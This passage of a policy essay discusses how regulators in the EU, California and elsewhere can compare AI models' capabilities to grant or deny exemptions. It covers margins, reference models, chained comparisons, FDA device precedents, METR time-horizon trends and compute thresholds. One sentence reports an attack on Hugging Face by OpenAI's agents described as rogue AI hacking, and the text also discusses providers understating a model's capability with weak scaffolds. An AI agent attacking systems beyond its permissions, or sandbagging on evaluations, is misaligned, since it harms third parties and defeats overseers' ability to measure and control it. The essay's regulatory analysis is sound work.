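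These doctrines limit federal agencies, and states have their own rules. California's legislature kept the power to change the definitions in SB 53, the state's AI law. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that earlier drafts let the attorney general adjust them by regulation, while the final version only has the Department of Technology recommend changes. If California adopted a comparison clause that worked the same way, it might need a new statute to replace a saturated benchmark.

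Evidence from a comparison must also satisfy the court that hears it. In federal trials, the side presenting an expert must show that the testimony probably rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, properly applied. Judges may ask whether anyone has tested the method, whether other experts have reviewed it, and what its error rate is. An equivalence test with a fixed margin has a clearly defined statistical error rate, but a secret benchmark that no outsider has examined would be much easier to attack. When a court reviews an agency's decision, it usually looks at the agency's record, so the agency must do this work before it decides.

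### Checking a developer's evidence in California

California's SB 53 relies mainly on what companies disclose. Companies design their own safety practices and publish the evidence behind them, and government bodies check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on implementing the law, describes this approach in its title. The idea comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned after vetoing SB 1047.

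The same approach could work for comparisons. A developer would submit both models' answers to every question, along with the full logs, and the regulator would check a random sample. If the developer had misreported 10% of the answers, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one of them. Checking a sample takes far less work than repeating the whole test.

A sample of logs wouldn't reveal that the developer had used a poor scaffold for the new model. To detect this, the regulator would have to rerun some tasks with better tools, which would require access and skilled staff. *Trust but Verify* concludes that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

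Finding enough independent people will be hard. Since working on that report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Such moves are normal in a small field, but a regulator should ask about testers' past and planned employment as well as their current contracts.

### What the written finding should contain

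Another expert should be able to repeat the comparison from the written finding and its attachments. The finding should include:

1. The legal clause, the burden of proof and the permitted error rate.
2. The exact version of each model, and a commitment from each provider to keep that version available for a repeat test.
3. The margin, the reason for it and the date when the parties fixed it.
4. The benchmarks, the reasons for choosing them and the digital fingerprint of any secret questions.
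5. The signed record of prompts, tools, computing budgets and failed runs.
6. Both models' answers to every question, with the scoring software and the calculations.
7. Every test that anyone ran for the comparison, including abandoned ones, and every departure from the plan.
8. The testers' names, funding and links to the companies.
9. Objections to the evidence, the response to each, and a list of what the regulator withheld and who was allowed to see it.
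10. The conclusion, and the date on which it applies.

Secret questions and their answers can go in a sealed attachment for authorised experts. The Code already requires providers to keep their documentation, including detailed descriptions of their evaluations, for at least 10 years after a model's release. It suggests that providers can show a test is reproducible by giving the AI Office their data, code and elicitation methods.

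A second expert who uses the stored answers should get exactly the same interval. If she reruns the models, the scores will vary a little, so the finding should include how much they varied between the original runs. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether a one-point change indicated an error.

The conclusion should also make clear whether the evidence or the default rule decided the case. For A and B, it could read:

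> On 200 questions, version 1.0 of B scored 2.0 points higher than version 2.1 of A (90% interval: 2.9 points lower to 6.9 points higher). The evidence does not show that B is more capable than A. But B does not qualify for the exemption, because the provider had the burden of proving that B's lead was under five points and did not meet it.

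## Keep the finding valid as models and tests change

The finding about A and B covers version 2.1 of A, version 1.0 of B and the testing methods available on one date. Even if the testers made no mistakes, the finding can stop being valid in four ways.

| What changes | Example | Clauses affected | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | B's provider trains it further on program code | All | Retest B |
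| The elicitation | Someone writes a scaffold that makes B much better at hacking | All | Retest both models |
| The reference model | A turns out to be more dangerous than its assessment suggested | Those that rely on A | Find another reference model, or assess B fully |
| The frontier | A rival releases a far stronger model | Those with a moving standard | Update the list of leading models |

A stronger rival model can affect a finding under the EU AI Act's "match or exceed" definition, which refers to the most advanced models, but not an exemption that depends on B being no more capable than A.

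### Updates and better elicitation

Providers update their models often, and many updates don't justify a new comparison. Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish changes in how a model runs, such as new hardware or a more efficient way of doing the same calculations, from changes, such as fine-tuning, that can alter its behaviour. They argue there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a new one. A regulator could test the behaviour directly, or rely on an indirect sign of change that takes less work to measure, such as the amount of computing or data used in fine-tuning.

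The amount of fine-tuning can indicate how much a model's behaviour has changed only if someone has already shown how the two are related. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose experiments to measure this, but they doubt that anyone will soon be able to guarantee in advance how far an update will change a model. A little extra training on software flaws could matter more to a clause about cyberattacks than a lot of extra training in French. A rule that ignored every update below a fixed amount of compute would therefore be risky, and rerunning a few hundred test questions is usually cheap.

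The provider should compare each new version with the one the testers examined. If it compares each version only with the previous one, five updates that each add one point will all look unimportant, even though together they make the model five points better.

A new scaffold can overturn a finding even if neither model has changed. Suppose B scored 64 and A scored 66 when the testers compared them. A year later, a new scaffold raises B to 75 and A to 69, so B leads by six points, twice the three-point margin. The original finding was right for the methods available then, but attackers will use the new ones. If B's provider has published its weights, the regulator can impose new duties but can't recall the copies. The regulator could therefore require such a model to score clearly below A from the start, for example by five points, to leave room for later discoveries.

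If testers improve elicitation for A alone, B would pass more easily because A's score would be higher, but A might also prove too dangerous to serve as a reference model.

### The Code's six-month rule

In that last case, Appendix 2 of the European Commission's Safety & Security Chapter gives a provider that relied on the old reference model six months to find another or complete the parts of the full risk assessment it skipped. If it does the assessment, it must also take on the duties it had avoided.

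During those six months, the exempt model can stay on the market although the main evidence for its exemption has gone. That delay is reasonable if the reference model lost its status because of a fault in its safeguards that the exempt model doesn't share. But it is too long if testers have found that the reference model can help someone build a weapon, because a model with similar capabilities can probably do the same.

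The Code's general duties make this less serious. Providers must keep assessing systemic risk throughout a model's life, run light tests at points they choose in advance, take serious incidents into account, and do a deeper assessment when the results warrant one. But Appendix 2 doesn't require anyone to re-examine reference models on fixed dates. The six-month period also doesn't begin when a new scaffold raises B's score but doesn't change A's status, so the provider has to catch that change through its general monitoring.

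### How fast the frontier moves

The evaluation organisation METR tracks progress with *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months.

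For the "match or exceed" test, Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the benchmarks, thresholds, models and testing instructions every six months. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, as METR's rate implies, they would grow about 3.2 times between updates. The best public models have reached 27 hours on METR's newer tasks, so at that rate the best models would reach about 86 hours by the next update. If testing and approval took two more months, time horizons would grow nearly fivefold before the new list applied.

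The growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take, including on tasks that some people failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is more than four months of progress at the current rate. A regulator can therefore use the trend to decide how often to update its list, but shouldn't write a threshold such as "a time horizon of 24 hours" into law.

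Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor also doesn't represent the same gain in capability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the AIs than tasks that take two minutes. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

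A more basic criticism is that the trend exaggerates progress in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October 2026. Naam is right that a benchmark trend can't predict how much office work a model will do. But the AI Act compares models with one another, so its list can become out of date even if all of them do poorly at messy real work.

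Progress may also speed up after a regulator has chosen its timetable. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was accelerating the company's own research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 19 months, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If so, a regulator that had planned to update a list every year would need to update it every six months to keep the same amount of progress between updates, or every four to nine months across that range. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

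An outdated list makes the "match or exceed" test too easy to meet. At the recent pace on CAISI's capability scale, a model that matched January's leaders would still count as one of the most advanced six months later. By then, the new leaders would solve 88% of the tasks that it solves half the time. Its provider would have unnecessary duties, but the public would lose little protection. The regulator can therefore keep the list fixed for six months so that developers can plan. It could judge each model by the list in force on its release date and let the provider ask for a review when the next list appears.

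### Small steps that add up

Suppose a fully assessed model scores 70, and its provider then gets exemptions for four models that are "no more capable". The provider compares each new model with the one before it. With a three-point margin, the four models could score 73, 76, 79 and 82. Every comparison is within the margin, but the last model scores 12 points higher than the only fully assessed one.

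If model A is comparable to model B, and B to model C, A may still not be comparable to C. Each comparison allows a small difference, and the differences can add up if they all go in the same direction. Differences between successive AI models probably will, since developers are trying to improve them. A carpenter cutting a series of boards avoids the same problem by measuring each one against the first instead of the previous one.

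A proper one-sided test slows the drift but doesn't stop it. With 1,900 questions on which the models disagree 20% of the time, a new model can score at most 1.3 points above its reference and still pass. A model that is truly two points better passes about a quarter of the time, so four such models in a row would all pass less than 1% of the time. With 20,000 questions, the limit rises to about 2.5 points, and all four would pass about three-quarters of the time, for a total gain of eight points. Larger tests make each comparison more accurate, but they also let a series of small increases pass more easily.

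Under a "match or exceed" clause, the standard can fall as models that score slightly lower are added to the list of leading models. Suppose the weakest leading model scores 85, and a new model at 82 is within the margin that counts as matching it. If the regulator adds the new model to the list, a model at 79 can then qualify by matching that one. A model that qualifies only because of the margin should have the legal duties but shouldn't be added to the list.

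Comparing every new model with the original, fully assessed one prevents small gains from adding up across successive exemptions. An exempt model's total lead over the original then can't exceed one margin, however many models come between them. The provider has to keep the original model usable so it can be retested, because an old score from an old scaffold isn't a fair comparison.

The Code mostly prevents an exempt model from becoming the reference for the next one. A reference model released after July 2025 must have completed the full risk assessment, but a "similarly safe or safer" model may have skipped parts of it. The six-month rule's phrase "previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full process implies that such a model hasn't completed it. On that reading, an exempt model can't become a reference, so every chain of comparisons ends after one step.

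A provider could argue that its exempt model completed the process, because the Code allowed it to skip the external evaluation. If the AI Office accepted that argument, each exempt model could be used to justify exempting the next, without limit. The argument is weak, given the Code's aim of reducing systemic risk, but one sentence of guidance could settle it.

The Code's allowance for minor capability increases makes sense for a single step. The provider should still measure the increase from the fully assessed model and keep a running total for each risk, because three individually harmless increases could add up to a material one.

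### What chains did in medical devices

American medical device law has allowed such chains of comparison since 1976. Under section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a manufacturer can bring many devices to market by showing FDA that they have "substantial equivalence" to an earlier device, called a predicate. The new device must have the same intended use. Its technology may differ if the manufacturer shows that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate and doesn't raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. FDA may have cleared the predicate by comparison too, so a device can rest on a long series of earlier devices that never went through a full review.

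Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced one such line in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013), from DePuy's ASR XL hip replacement back through 95 devices and more than five decades. FDA cleared the implant without a clinical trial. DePuy recalled it in 2010, after a British registry found that about 13% of patients had needed another operation within five years. DePuy had combined features of several earlier devices, and similarity to each of them didn't show that the combination would work.

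A chain of comparisons can also continue after an earlier product in it proves faulty. In 1998, FDA cleared a surgical sling for incontinence using an earlier product, ProteGen, as a predicate. ProteGen's manufacturer recalled it in 1999, but the newer sling kept its clearance and became a predicate for others. The statute excludes a predicate only if FDA removed it from the market or a court found it unlawful, so a voluntary recall doesn't disqualify it. The Code's six-month rule is much better in this respect because it requires the provider to justify the later model again.

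Kadakia and colleagues (2023), in the medical journal *JAMA*, examined devices with FDA's most serious class of recall. Of those whose predicates they could trace, 44% had relied on a predicate with the same class of recall. This suggests that problems can pass from one device to the next, although some kinds of device are simply riskier than others.

In 2011, the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, recommended replacing the 510(k) system because it wasn't designed to establish that devices are safe. The Institute stressed that it wasn't calling devices already on the market unsafe. Clearance by comparison has let manufacturers make thousands of modest improvements without repeating expensive trials, and most devices cleared this way have never had a serious recall.

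Comparing a new product with its early predecessors is much easier for AI regulators than for FDA. A hip replacement can take years to fail, and some of the ASR XL's predecessors had long been off the market. Testers can run a new AI model and its original reference model side by side in a few days, if the provider has kept both. So there is little excuse for comparing a model only with its immediate predecessor.

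### Six ways to fix the standard

| Approach | Stability | Accuracy | Ease of avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference model | High | Good for a known danger, poor for tracking the frontier | Hard if later models can't replace it |
| Moving reference models | Low unless each list has a date | Good for tracking the frontier | Moderate, through chains or pressure over the list |
| Training compute alone | High | Falls as training becomes more efficient | Easy, through distillation or better methods |
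| List of named models | High between updates | Good for models on the list, none for new ones | Very easy, by releasing a new version |
| Expiry date | High, since everyone knows it in advance | Depends on the test at renewal | Moderate, by releasing a model just before a stricter test |
| Compute as a rebuttable presumption | High for most developers | Better than compute alone | Harder if the regulator can also designate models below the line |

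A fixed reference model best suits a "no more capable" clause, because the danger of helping an attacker doesn't shrink when rival models improve. A regularly updated list of reference models suits a "match or exceed" clause, which is meant to follow the frontier. A list of named models is a useful public record of who has duties today, but it can't be the whole rule.

An expiry date can be combined with any of the others, because it forces a review even if nobody has reported a change. An exemption could last 12 months, but end earlier if the provider fine-tunes the model, the reference loses its status or a new scaffold raises scores by more than the margin. If nothing has changed, the provider could renew it by rerunning the original tests with the best current scaffold. California may create regular occasions for retesting. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting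 even stronger* (2026) includes recommendations for independent safety testing during training, development and deployment.

### Should compute or capability trigger the duty?

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish posted on X about the compute used to train "Most of the Claude models we released this year", including some that had advanced the frontier (quoted and linked in a reply to backslashN, *backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish said that these models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, some of them considerably less. backslashN reports his clarification that the figure includes later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers.

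Some of the most capable models of 2026 therefore fall outside the definition of a frontier model in California, New York and Illinois, which starts at 10²⁶ FLOP. Anthropic hasn't said which ones, though the same reply includes a guess that its Mythos and Fable models are above the threshold and several Opus models are below it. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* defines a company as a frontier developer once it has trained, or started to train, one model above the threshold. One such model can therefore keep a company subject to the law, but duties that apply to each frontier model don't cover the company's models below the threshold, however capable they are.

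McCandlish argued that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms, and that regulators should also consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research. Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers. McCandlish expects this change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently and so has more models between the current and proposed thresholds.

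He also said that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold had left the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents outside regulation. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports the state's view that the attack didn't meet SB 53's incident-reporting threshold. Compute may not have been the reason, since the law also limits which kinds of incident a developer must report. The case is therefore weaker evidence against compute thresholds than the figures for Claude are.

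Those figures also weaken a common argument for using compute, which is that outsiders can verify it. McCandlish said people outside the company had generally overestimated how much compute Claude needed, and leading developers usually keep such numbers secret. A regulator with access to a company's records can still check them, but competitors, journalists and researchers mostly can't. They can, however, run a benchmark on any model the public can use.

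Another simple measure wouldn't necessarily do better. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that developers pace their work partly by *pretraining loss*, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to write code and solve science problems. Two models could therefore have the same loss but very different skills when they are released.

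The case for writing capability into the law is that compute thresholds err in both directions. Maldonado cites a projection by Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will have passed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those models will be ordinary by then, while efficient models below the threshold may be among the strongest. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every year, a model trained in 2026 with 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be as capable as one trained in 2023 with 10²⁶. Maldonado wants Congress to have CAISI develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly.

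The case for a crude compute threshold is that developers can plan around it before training starts, and courts can apply it without hearing experts on scaffolds and margins. A comparison rule that is accurate on average can still be unfair to a developer who learns only after release that it applied. Compute also doesn't saturate the way benchmarks do. California and New York both tried comparison clauses and fell back on compute.

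The European dispute involves the same trade-off, but the main complaint there is that the threshold is too low, a point the chairs of the Safety & Security Chapter raised in 2025. By April 2026, tens of models were likely to pass it within months, according to Bertuzzi, and experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it. The Commission hadn't committed to doing so. Article 51(3) lets it amend the threshold without new legislation as algorithms and hardware become more efficient.

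Many in Europe therefore consider the same number too low, while Anthropic considers it right for the United States. These positions are closer than they seem, because Anthropic's proposal covers only large developers. California's strictest rules already apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million. The AI Act's presumption applies regardless of company size, so a low threshold there also covers small companies.

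McCandlish's figures are a strong reason not to raise the European threshold to 10²⁶. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 would then fall outside the presumption, including some that have advanced the frontier. The Commission could still designate them one by one, but it would have to prove that each was capable enough. Keeping the threshold at 10²⁵ and making the presumption easier to contest would put that work on the providers, who have the models and know how they trained them.

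This would be affordable if the first test were simple. Suppose 200 models pass the threshold and 180 of them are well behind the frontier. Hobbhahn and colleagues' criteria limit each benchmark to about $1,000 and three days of one person's work. At those limits, running six benchmarks on each of the 180 models would take about $1.1 million and 15 years of staff time in total, and less if providers shared the set-up. Newer tests that can still separate the leading models would cost more, but they are unnecessary for models far behind the frontier. The Commission would have to accept a clear shortfall on a published list of tests as enough to rebut the presumption, and it may not do so under its present "manifestly" standard.

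The American states lack the other half of this arrangement, a way to cover a capable model that falls below the threshold, though they may soon reconsider. The California Department of Technology's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* sets 1 January 2027 as the deadline for the department's first annual recommendations on whether to change the definition of a frontier model. That deadline is four weeks after McCandlish's statement.
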